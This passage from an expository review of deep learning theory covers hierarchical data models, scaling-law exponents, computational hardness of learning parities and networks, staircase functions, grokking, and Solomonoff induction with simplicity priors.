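Doubling the length of the input multiplies the number of examples needed by eight but squares the number of possible inputs. The number of examples needed therefore grows polynomially with the length, avoiding the curse of dimensionality.

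Cagnetta and colleagues also showed how gradient descent could do the counting. They analysed a simplified network that takes one pair as input. In the first training step, the change in the weights for a pair depends only on how often that pair occurs with each class. With enough data, synonyms have nearly the same counts, so the hidden units learn to respond to them in the same way.

### Experiments with the model

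The researchers trained networks on many versions of the task and recorded how many examples they needed to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For convolutional networks with one more layer than the task has levels, the number closely followed n_c × mᴸ, regardless of the number of symbols. Fully connected networks gave similar results if they were deep enough. Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, even on tasks with only two levels.

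Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples in the lazy regime, where their internal features hardly change, even when their wiring matched the task. To see what the successful networks had learned, the researchers swapped pairs in the input for synonyms and measured how much the internal representation changed. The representation stopped changing in response to these swaps at about the same number of training examples at which test error fell.

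The most revealing experiment kept the hierarchy but used rules that made each pair occur equally often in every class, at every level. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, particularly with more than two symbols, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the simplest case of this altered task.

The altered task is as compositional as the original, but no small part of its input is related to the class. The assumption that small parts are related to the class is much more specific than compositional sparsity, and it explains why networks can fail on parity while succeeding on other hierarchical tasks. Staircase functions are similar in that a learner can detect the first piece before it has learned the rest.

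These tasks can be learned from fewer examples than deep networks need. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that grouping pairs with similar counts across all the classes would take about √n_c × mᴸ examples, or about 1,450 instead of 4,096. They did not establish whether ordinary training can achieve this.

### Do photographs and text fit the model?

Cagnetta and colleagues roughly estimated how many training examples CIFAR-10 requires. With 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives between 1,250 and 33,750, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs and the range is wide enough to fit quite different results.

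The model's predictions about image generators are easier to test. Favero and his co-workers trained diffusion models on data from a similar hierarchy, and found that the number of examples they need to learn to generate such data is again polynomial in the length of the input. The theory also predicts a phase transition, an abrupt change at a certain point in the generative process, which they then found in real images and text. Favero takes this as support for the view that natural data are compositional. It is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 estimate, though other kinds of structure might also produce an abrupt change.

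In language, a more direct sign of hierarchy is how quickly the correlation between two words weakens with distance. If each word depended only on the one before it, and each step preserved 70% of the correlation, two words 32 steps apart would have a correlation of 0.7³², or about 0.00001. In a tree with two branches at each level, the path between two words that far apart typically goes up about five levels and down five, so their correlation is about 0.7¹⁰, or 0.03. In general, correlations in the tree fall as a *power law*, in proportion to n^(−β) at distance n, while correlations in the chain fall exponentially.

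Correlations in real text do fall roughly as a power law. Many other properties of natural data also follow power laws, including the frequencies of words and the strengths of coarse and fine patterns in images. A hierarchy explains the slow decline in correlations, but other processes may also produce it.

### Predicting scaling laws from text

As a language model gets more training text, its loss usually falls as a power law:

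loss = E + B·P^(−α),

where P is the number of *tokens* (words or word fragments) in the training text and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. The exponent α measures how much additional data help. If it depends on the structure of language, one should be able to predict it from measurements of the text.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this with an argument like the one for the random hierarchy model. Let the correlation between tokens at distance n fall as n^(−β). With P tokens of text, the sampling noise is about 1/√P, so a learner can detect correlations only up to the distance n\* at which n\*^(−β) = P^(−1/2). This gives

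n\* = P^(1/(2β)).

Next, let the loss of the best possible prediction from the previous n tokens approach its final value as n^(−γ). If a network makes good use of the context up to n\* and none beyond it, its excess loss is n\*^(−γ), so

α = γ/(2β).

More training text reduces the loss because it lets the network use a longer context.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted α | Reduction in excess loss from ten times as much text |
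|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 28% |

The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The slopes of the learning curves were close to the predictions. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide when rescaled using β and γ, and they roughly did.

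This is one of the few cases where a measured property of natural data predicts how a feature-learning network improves. However, the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, because there are far too many possible contexts to calculate it by counting words. They got similar values with several kinds of model, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the prediction still uses some information from trained networks.

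It also assumes that the network quickly learns to use the context within n\*. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues found evidence for this in their transformers for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would then improve more slowly on the same text. β and γ describe the language, but they determine the exponent only for learners with a suitable bias, and nobody has proved which networks have it.

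Some results fit the prediction less well. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, so the researchers used only the shorter distances. For one type of transformer on TinyStories, the rescaled curves coincided best when β was between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured value, though the overall learning curve was still compatible with the prediction. In all the experiments, n\* was at most a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and it is unknown whether the formula holds at that scale.

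### Scaling laws without parts

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that power-law learning curves do not require a hierarchy or even power laws in the data. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and trained small transformers to predict the next point in a random walk along the links. The next point depends only on the current one, and all points have a similar number of links. The loss still fell as a power law in both the amount of data and the number of weights.

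They then used data that was progressively closer to real language. The simplest was text in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities taken from a large collection of web pages. They sampled the next two datasets from a one-layer transformer and a two-layer transformer. The table gives the average exponents for small transformers trained on each kind of data.

| Training data | Exponent for amount of data | Exponent for number of weights |
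|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the one before | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for data is almost the same for real text as for text with no phrases or sentences. On the simplified text, a learner can improve just by estimating the text's table of probabilities more accurately, without using a longer context. A matching exponent is therefore poor evidence of a hierarchy unless other evidence, such as the rescaled curves, supports the mechanism behind it.

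The exponents for real text are also about three times as large as those Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted. The two groups used different texts and models, but the fitting method may also matter. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the constant E can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues' theory is about the loss above this constant, but they use the whole loss to rescale the curves. Subtracting E could change both the measured and the predicted exponents, and it is unclear whether they would still agree.

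The exponent for the number of weights falls from 0.98 to about 0.5 as the text becomes more like real language. The formula γ/(2β) cannot predict this change because it applies only when the amount of data, rather than the size of the network, limits performance.

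## Why does training succeed when learning a network is hard in general?

Deep networks failed on Cagnetta and colleagues' altered hierarchical task even after training on most of the possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. A learner can have enough examples to determine the answer and still have no practical way to compute it. Theorists have good reason to think this is true of many functions that small neural networks can represent. Training works on photographs and text, so the functions to be learned there must have some property that the hard functions lack.

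### Finding ten bits among a hundred

Suppose each input is a list of 100 random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the output is the product of 10 of them. The learner knows the rule has this form but not which 10 bits it uses, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets.

Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets. After 44 examples, about one wrong set is likely to be left, and after 54 the chance that any is left is about 1 in 1,000. So the learner needs very little data, but finding the set that fits is hard.

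The learner can't improve a guess one bit at a time, because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than one with no correct bits. If nine of the guessed bits are right and one is wrong, the nine shared bits cancel when we multiply the guess's output by the true output. This leaves the product of two independent random bits, which is +1 half the time, so the guess matches the true output on 50% of inputs.

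Gradient descent has the same problem. At the start of training on the squared error, the labels affect each weight's update only through the average of the label times some function g of the input. For random bits, the squared correlations of g with all parities add up to at most 1. With 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate parities, g's correlation with the true one is typically at most 0.00000024. An average over B examples has a sampling error of about 1/√B, so detecting this correlation takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ examples.

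The *statistical query* model extends this argument to every method that learns only from noisy averages over the data. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that finding the k relevant bits among n takes on the order of nᵏ queries for such averages, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify them.

Other methods can do much better when all the labels are correct. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per bit for whether that bit counts toward the parity. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves these equations in about a million steps from slightly more than 100 examples. But it fails if even a few labels are wrong. Researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, and cryptographers have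 based ciphers on this belief.

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks come close to the statistical query limit. With 10 to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 mattered, many kinds of network found the right bits within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, given a suitable step size. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some would have if training were a random search. The gradient was slightly larger for the relevant inputs from the start, so their weights grew long before the error changed. However, the largest of these problems has only 27,405 candidate sets, and the number of steps grew faster on larger problems.

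### Hardness results for neural networks

Some of the best-known hardness results concern exact fitting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a threshold network with three units, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method would also solve a huge range of problems that have no known fast solution. But this result applies only when the answer must be a network of that size. It does not rule out *improper learning*, in which the learner may return any function that predicts well, such as a much larger network.

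Results on improper learning usually rely on assumptions from cryptography. One such assumption involves *local pseudorandom generators*. A generator of this kind uses a secret string of n bits and a fixed public rule P that reads a few of them, say five. It produces each output bit by applying P to five randomly chosen positions in the secret. The assumption is that, for a suitable P, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a long list of these outputs from coin tosses, even when given the positions.

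This gives a learning problem in which the input names five positions and the label is the output of P. A small network with the secret stored in its weights computes every label correctly. But a learner that predicted new labels well could tell them from coin tosses, so if the assumption is true, no efficient learner can predict them well. With a secret of 1,000 bits, a few thousand examples could in principle be enough to determine the secret, as in the parity problem.

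In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) used this assumption to prove that shallow ReLU networks are hard to learn even when the inputs follow a bell curve. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) asked whether the hard cases depend on finely tuned weights. They added random noise to the target network's weights, and learning was still hard. The table compares their results with earlier ones that they review.

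| Target network | Inputs | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Any distribution | Hard | Refuting random logical formulas is hard |
| One hidden layer, weights not close to redundant | Bell curve | An efficient algorithm exists | None about cryptography |
| One hidden layer, noise added to weights | Random bits plus noise | Hard | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Two hidden layers, with or without noise added to weights | Bell curve | Hard | Local pseudorandom generators exist |

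Nobody has proved that local pseudorandom generators exist, although one candidate has resisted all known attacks.

Other results restrict the learning method instead. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that a polynomial number of gradient descent steps is not enough to learn ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, because these networks can compute every parity. This theorem covers gradient descent on the full dataset but not the usual version, which uses a few examples at a time. On some specially designed networks, training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, but these networks bear little resemblance to the ones people use.

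Restricting the data to a low-dimensional surface does not remove the difficulty either. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* constructs a surface on which some coordinates look almost exactly like random bits, so the cryptographic argument still applies.

In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy concludes from such theorems that a network that can express the correct function may still be unable to learn it. Even when some setting of the weights fits the data perfectly, learning can be infeasible for gradient descent and every other algorithm. So deep learning must assume more than that the network can represent the target function. A tutorial abstract from the IEEE Information Theory Society (2020) makes the same argument and adds that modern networks can represent too many functions for that assumption alone to ensure generalisation. The functions that networks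 learn in practice belong to some smaller class, which nobody has described.

These are worst-case results, so a class counts as hard if it contains some hard functions, even if most are easy. Proving that training works on a rich class also faces a mathematical obstacle. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) reports that no efficient learning algorithm is known for circuits with two layers of threshold gates. Finding one and proving that it works would also settle open questions about what such circuits cannot compute, since even an algorithm slightly faster than brute force can yield functions that they cannot compute. Theorists may therefore be unable to prove that training succeeds even where it does.

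### Targets that depend on a few directions

Positive results exist for narrower classes. In a *multi-index model*, the target depends on an input x with d coordinates only through a few directions:

f(x) = h(u₁·x, …, u_M·x), with M much smaller than d.

In the simplest case, there is a single direction u, and z = u·x follows a standard normal distribution. The network has to find u, but a randomly chosen weight direction w has an overlap m = w·u of only about 1/√d. The *information exponent* of h determines how quickly this overlap grows. It is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of h(z)·He_k(z) is not zero, where the He_k are the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on.

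The function z³ has an information exponent of 1, because the average of z³ × z is 3. The function z³ − 3z has an exponent of 3, because subtracting 3z removes the part that correlates with z.

Early in training, the gradient that increases m is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. With d = 10,000, m starts near 0.01, so this factor is 1 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3. If each step uses one new example, the number of steps grows roughly as d for k = 1 and k = 2, and as dᵏ⁻¹ for larger k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, training takes about 10,000 steps for z³ (k = 1) and 100 million for z³ − 3z (k = 3).

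### Staircases and leaps

With several relevant inputs, it also matters how the parts of the target are related. Compare a single product with a staircase function, both on 100 random bits:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

A learner that checks correlations to find the product's relevant inputs has to search through 161,700 whole triples. It can find the staircase's inputs one at a time, with at most 100 checks for x₁, 99 for x₂ and 98 for x₃. A network does not explicitly make these checks, but once its units respond to x₁, the gradient from x₁x₂ becomes large enough to reveal x₂.

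Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this property with the *leap*. When the target is written as a sum of products of inputs, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ has leap 4, because its products add one, two and four new inputs.

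They conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps to learn a target with leap L, if it sees a new example at each step. Kernel methods need at least about d^D examples or features regardless of the leap, where D is the number of inputs in the longest product. The table applies these formulas with d = 100 and leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

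| Target | Leap | Network: steps | Kernel method: examples or features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |

Adding a term to a target can therefore make it far easier to learn. Abbe and colleagues saw this stepwise learning in a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs. The target was the sum of four terms, which were the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages, with long plateaus between them, as the network learned one term after another.

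Only parts of the conjecture have been proved. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that, for very wide two-layer networks, a leap of 1 is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also sufficient, except for rare choices of coefficients, such as some symmetric ones. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks on bell-curve inputs, but they trained the layers separately and considered only some targets. All this work assumes that the input coordinates are independent and that the target depends on only a few directions in the input.

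### Changing the loss or reusing examples

The information exponent depends on the training method as well as the target. The first gradient contains the label y when training uses squared error, but only the sign of y when it uses absolute error. For the target y = z³ − 3z, the average of sign(y) × z is −0.44, so the first gradient carries information about the direction with absolute error but not with squared error, and the effective exponent falls from 3 to 1.

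Using the same example twice can have a similar effect. The first update changes the network's output on that example in proportion to y, so the second gradient contains terms in y². For the same target, the average of y² × (z² − 1) is 36 rather than zero, so the exponent drops to 2.

Neither change makes a parity easier to detect in this way, because its label has only two values, so any function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of y. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that repeated passes over the data would still reduce the number of examples needed to about d^max(L/2, 1), or 1,000 instead of 10,000 for x₁x₂x₃ with d = 100.

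### What a network learns if it trains for long enough

*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) describes the features that very wide two-layer networks learn given unlimited training time. The networks are trained by gradient descent with random noise added to every step. Training this way is equivalent to minimising the training error plus a penalty on weights that cluster together. The strength of the noise is called the temperature.

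In this analysis, the target is a weighted average of M units, each with its own hidden direction. Despite the penalty, the trained network's weights gather around those M directions at low temperature, without any prior specification that only a few directions matter. With N examples and input dimension d, the error then falls roughly as Md/N. For a single hidden direction it falls as d/N, whereas kernel methods that use the random starting features have an error of at least about dᵏ/N on noisy data, where k is the information exponent. With d = 100 and k = 3, dᵏ/N is 10,000 times as large as d/N.

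If the exponent is even, the weights can gather around both u and −u, because the leading part of the target is the same for both.

These theorems are consistent with the hardness results because they apply to the limit of very long training, on a time scale that grows exponentially with the number of examples. They also assume that d stays fixed as N grows and that the network uses the same activation function as the target. Shang and colleagues give counterexamples in which the activations differ and the network fails to adapt. So they have identified the structure this method eventually finds, but have not determined what it finds quickly.

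### A search for programs?

A more ambitious hypothesis is that deep learning is a tractable form of *program synthesis*, the search for a program that reproduces a set of examples. On this view, training tends to find compact algorithms made of simple, reusable steps, which generalise because they capture how the data arose. Versions of this idea are common among researchers at AI companies and people who reverse-engineer networks, but nobody has made it into a precise theory.

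Some of the best evidence comes from small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Such a network first memorises its training examples, with little success on others. Much later in training, it suddenly becomes accurate on new pairs of numbers, an effect called *grokking*. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind this. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, in effect storing sines and cosines at a few frequencies k. It then uses trigonometric identities to give each possible answer c to the sum a + b the score

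cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 at k = 1 but −0.97 at k = 52, so adding the scores from several frequencies singles out the right answer. The training data contained only addition problems and their answers, with nothing about circles or cosines.

Similar evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that a unit that responds to cars takes its input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Those units depend on detectors for shapes and edges, which the network also uses for other objects.

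Explanations as complete as the one for modular addition are rare, and researchers can usually account for only a small part of a large language model. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that a network could contain a program that current tools cannot read. In 2017, Jonas and Kording used methods from neuroscience to study a chip running Atari games and recovered little of how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because failing to find a program is only weak evidence against it.

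The main difficulty, which supporters acknowledge, is that program search is intractable in general. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and no known shortcut always works. It is also unclear what it means for continuous weights to implement one discrete program rather than another. One speculative answer to the search problem is that programs with shared parts lie near each other in weight space, so gradient descent can move from simple programs to more complex ones while the loss keeps falling.

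For gradient descent to find a short program in reasonable time, the program must also have parts that reduce the loss before the rest is in place. Parity has a very short program, but gradient descent cannot find it in any reasonable time because it has no such parts. Staircase functions are a small, well-understood example of functions that can be learned part by part.

### Do natural tasks provide intermediate signals?

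A small change to the parity problem shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose each of the 100 bits is +1 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, so that its average is 0.5. After subtracting this average from each input, the output has a correlation of about 0.0015 with each relevant input and none with the others. About 20 million examples would be enough to pick out the ten relevant bits one at a time. That is still a lot of data for a simple rule, but roughly a million times less than before. Pixels and words are much further from independent fair coin tosses than these bits are.

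Indirect evidence also suggests that natural labels contain easy parts. Kernel methods reach small errors on CIFAR-10 without learning any features, which would be impossible if the labels behaved like a parity of many pixels. In text, the last few words alone help predict the next one. Both observations suggest that natural tasks have an easy first step, but they are weaker evidence that each later step is easy to learn after the one before.

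Irregular inputs do not guarantee such steps, since Daniely and colleagues proved that learning is hard for some inputs that are noisy and are not fair bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that learning from final answers alone can be hard even when the process that produces them has few steps. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that the text used to train language models contains many of the intermediate steps. If so, the models may avoid this problem.

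Nobody seems to have measured the leap directly for photographs or text, and it is not obvious how to do so. The definition assumes that the inputs are independent and that the target depends on only a few of them, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a label can depend on the whole image. *The merged-staircase property* suggests studying other function spaces in future work, and notes that the number of relevant inputs may be the wrong measure of difficulty for deeper networks.

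## Could one universal preference for simplicity be the answer?

A very short program can compute parity, but ordinary networks learn parity badly, so they cannot simply favour the shortest program that fits the data. Several researchers still think that a preference for short programs is the best idealised account of why similar networks succeed on so many kinds of data. The idea goes back to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that uses every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. The method has a strong guarantee, but no computer can run it, and which programs are short depends on the programming language.

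### A mixture of all programs

Suppose a learner reads a string of bits one at a time and gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. If it gave probability p to the bit that comes, its loss on that bit is log₂(1/p). The loss is 1 bit for a 50% guess and 0.152 bits for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence.

*Solomonoff induction* treats every program as a predictor and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. After each bit of data, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave to the bit. It predicts the next bit by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

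Imagine there are only three programs. "Always 1" is 3 bits long, "alternate 1 and 0" is 4 bits, and "toss a fair coin" is 2 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/4. After the string 1111, the first still has weight 1/8, the second has 0 and the third has 1/64. The mixture now gives a probability of 17/18, or 94%, that the next bit is 1. After ten 1s in total, this rises to 99.9%.

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) describes the same method in terms of random input. The probability of a string x is the chance that a computer fed with coin tosses will print output that begins with x. This equals the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the minimal programs that produce such output, where ℓ is each program's length in bits. The shortest of these programs usually contributes most of the sum.

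The guarantee follows from one inequality. The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum of terms wᵢνᵢ(x), where wᵢ is the weight of program i and νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to x. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

loss of the mixture − loss of program i ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ) = ℓᵢ.

This difference in loss is called *regret*. The bound holds for every string, whatever its source. If a 500-bit program gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9, it loses about 152,000 bits on a million-bit string. The mixture loses at most 500 bits more, even though no one specified that program in advance.

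A similar result holds for random data. If the data come from a source μ whose probabilities a program can compute, then the total expected squared error is at most of order K(μ), no matter how many predictions are made. Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) starts from this result.

### Why nobody can run it

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the obstacle with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a string by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives at most 50%. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step. But a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate the string, and so predict it with no loss. Every computable predictor therefore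 has unlimited regret against some other computable predictor, so no computable method can have Solomonoff's guarantee.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, widened the class of predictors to include programs that may stop producing output. The mixture's probabilities for whole strings then belong to the wider class, and a computer can approach them from below by running all programs for longer and longer. But a prediction for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities. Estimates of this ratio converge, but they can both rise and fall, so one never knows how close the current estimate is. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is again a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

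### Compressible data and simple sequences

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets and neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, an argument Wilson relied on. They infer that a single flexible learner can succeed in many fields.

For the data, they compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB, counting the decompression program. If all datasets of the original sizes were equally likely, the chance of one compressing this well would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987) for the reviews and 10^(−47,632,711,550) for the speech. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed sizes rose to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB. Much of the saving therefore depended on the order of the contents.

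Goldblum and colleagues also used trained networks to compress labels. Recording a label takes log₂(1/p) bits if the network gives it probability p. If a network gave every correct label in CIFAR-10 a probability of 0.9, the 50,000 training labels would take about 7,600 bits instead of 166,000. The total is still smaller if storing the network itself takes less than the 158,000 bits saved. They achieved such overall compression on CIFAR-10, on a similar dataset with 100 classes, and on most of the tabular datasets they tried.

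They prove a matching result for random labels. With high probability, the number of bits any classifier saves on such labels is at most slightly more than the length of its own description. For a million random yes-or-no labels and a 10,000-bit classifier, the limit is about 0.01 bits per label, which is equivalent to getting about 56% of the labels right.

In one of several experiments on networks, Goldblum and colleagues turned each column of a table into a pixel and trained a small image network on the result. The network predicted outcomes such as airline delays well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The Occam bound came close to the measured test error, and they conclude that a preference for low complexity explains nearly all of this success. That is a stronger conclusion than the bound supports, because even a tight bound does not identify the network's bias.

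Another experiment used GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers listed number sequences produced by short formulas built from the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of its shortest formula. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and larger versions assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller ones did. But GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which contains many simple sequences.

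GPT-2 models with random weights are better evidence about bias because they have learned nothing. Goldblum and colleagues had such models generate strings of ten binary digits, and measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Only 52 of the 1,024 possible strings have a complexity of 5 or less, but the untrained models were exponentially more likely to produce strings of low complexity. The researchers also compared 100-digit strings from untrained models, trained models and coin tosses, using 100,000 strings from each. On average, both kinds of model produced simpler strings than the coin tosses did.

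However, repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity, and a network that only tends to repeat itself would pass this test. The parity string 0110100110010110… never settles into a repeating block, so the ten-symbol measure doesn't reflect the fact that a short program can generate it.

Goldblum and colleagues also showed that one learner can suit both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better than a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet. A weighted combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, did well on both datasets. This supports the use of soft biases, though the researchers decided what counted as simple.

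### Simple in which language?

The argument needs three premises: real data have low complexity, networks favour low complexity, and a learner with that preference generalises on such data. All three depend on the language used to measure complexity.

The identity function f₁ and the cubic f₂ both fit the three observations in the 19-number example. Suppose the shortest program for f₁ in some language takes 5 bits and the shortest for f₂ takes 20. With weights of 2^(−ℓ), f₁ starts out 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as probable as f₂. We can define a new language in which the single bit 0 means f₂, and 1 followed by a program from the first language means whatever that program meant there. The new language can express everything the first one could, using one extra bit. But f₁ now takes 6 bits and f₂ takes 1, so f₂ starts out 32 times as probable as f₁. Because both functions fit the observations equally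 well, the observations don't change these odds.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity point to the *invariance theorem*, according to which changing the language alters the complexity of every string by at most a constant. In this example, the constant is about 20 bits, and a longer series of observations would soon outweigh it. But Sterkenburg points out that we can make the difference for a given string as large as we like by choosing the languages. The theorem therefore does little to constrain predictions from a fixed amount of data.

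This is only a small problem for the premise about data. The reviews and recordings compress by billions of bits in an ordinary language, and only a very contrived language would reverse that. But the premise is weak, because almost any regularity makes data compressible, including the unequal frequencies of letters.

The premise about networks is more vulnerable. Any prior ν is a simplicity prior in some language, because some code describes each x in about log₂(1/ν(x)) bits. Even a network that favoured erratic functions would favour "simple" ones in a language that gave those functions short descriptions. The claim that networks prefer simplicity is informative only if researchers fix the language before looking at the network, as Goldblum and colleagues did with their formulas and Mingard and colleagues did with Lempel–Ziv compression. Even then, the result applies only to the chosen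 measure, and such measures differ on whether parity is simple.

Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity plays any part in the premise that links the preference to success. The regret bound requires only that every program has some positive weight. If the weights did not follow program length, the bound would be log₂(1/wᵢ) with the new weights, and the method would still converge on every computable pattern. Because the weights add up to at most 1, they must eventually become small along an infinite list of programs, but the theory does not determine which programs should come early.

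For the same reason, Sterkenburg doubts the common view that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard for machine learning to approach. Any method that a computer can run counts as an approximation of it under some choice of universal language and time limits. No such method is reliable on all computable patterns, which is the distinctive property of Solomonoff induction. He finds the match between networks and Lempel–Ziv compression interesting, but only as a starting point. He concludes that every usable method, including deep learning, has restrictive assumptions, and that researchers should work out which data those assumptions suit.

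### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that choosing the language that has served well so far cannot justify a bias to someone who starts without one. Suppose there are N prediction problems, each with n inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the complete correct functions for the first m. Then k^((N−m)n) sequences of functions agree with what it has seen. Each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next in the same number of those sequences, k^((N−m−1)n).

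The proof reuses the basic no-free-lunch count. It numbers the kⁿ functions, then treats a problem's position in the sequence as the input and the number of the function that solves it as the output. Each past problem is then a single training example. With two inputs and yes-or-no outputs, there are four functions. If the identity function solved the first two of three problems, four sequences remain possible, one for each function that could solve the third.

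Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Every day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures whose functions return that number survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function is correct for those three numbers. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will survive the next new number. Selection improves performance on new numbers only if the initial population was already weighted towards suitable functions.

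They use this result against Goldblum and colleagues, whose case for low complexity rests on its success with existing datasets. The objection is sound if the aim is to justify a preference for simplicity, but it is less of a problem if the aim is to explain why networks work. If networks favour a specified kind of simplicity and photographs have it, that would explain why networks have succeeded on photographs, even if nothing could prove to a complete sceptic that the next problem will be similar.

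### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with *accessibility*, or how short a description is for someone who already has certain information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, a compressed file is shorter, and a command that downloads the play is shorter still. For a reader who knows where to find it, "Text of Hamlet" is enough. A learner's *information vantage point* is everything it can already draw on. Ebtekar and colleagues model this as a universal computer with access to a store of data q, which might be a snapshot of the internet, including all the programming languages in use.

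Let M_q be Solomonoff induction for programs that can consult q, and let p be the code of any rival predictor. Their Theorem 3 states that on any data x,

loss of M_q − loss of p ≤ I_q(p : x) + c.

The constant c depends only on the reference computer. The term I_q(p : x) is the information that p contains about x beyond what q already provides:

I_q(p : x) = log₂ M_{p,q}(x) − log₂ M_q(x),

where M_{p,q} can consult both p and q. In other words, it is the number of bits that access to p saves in predicting x.

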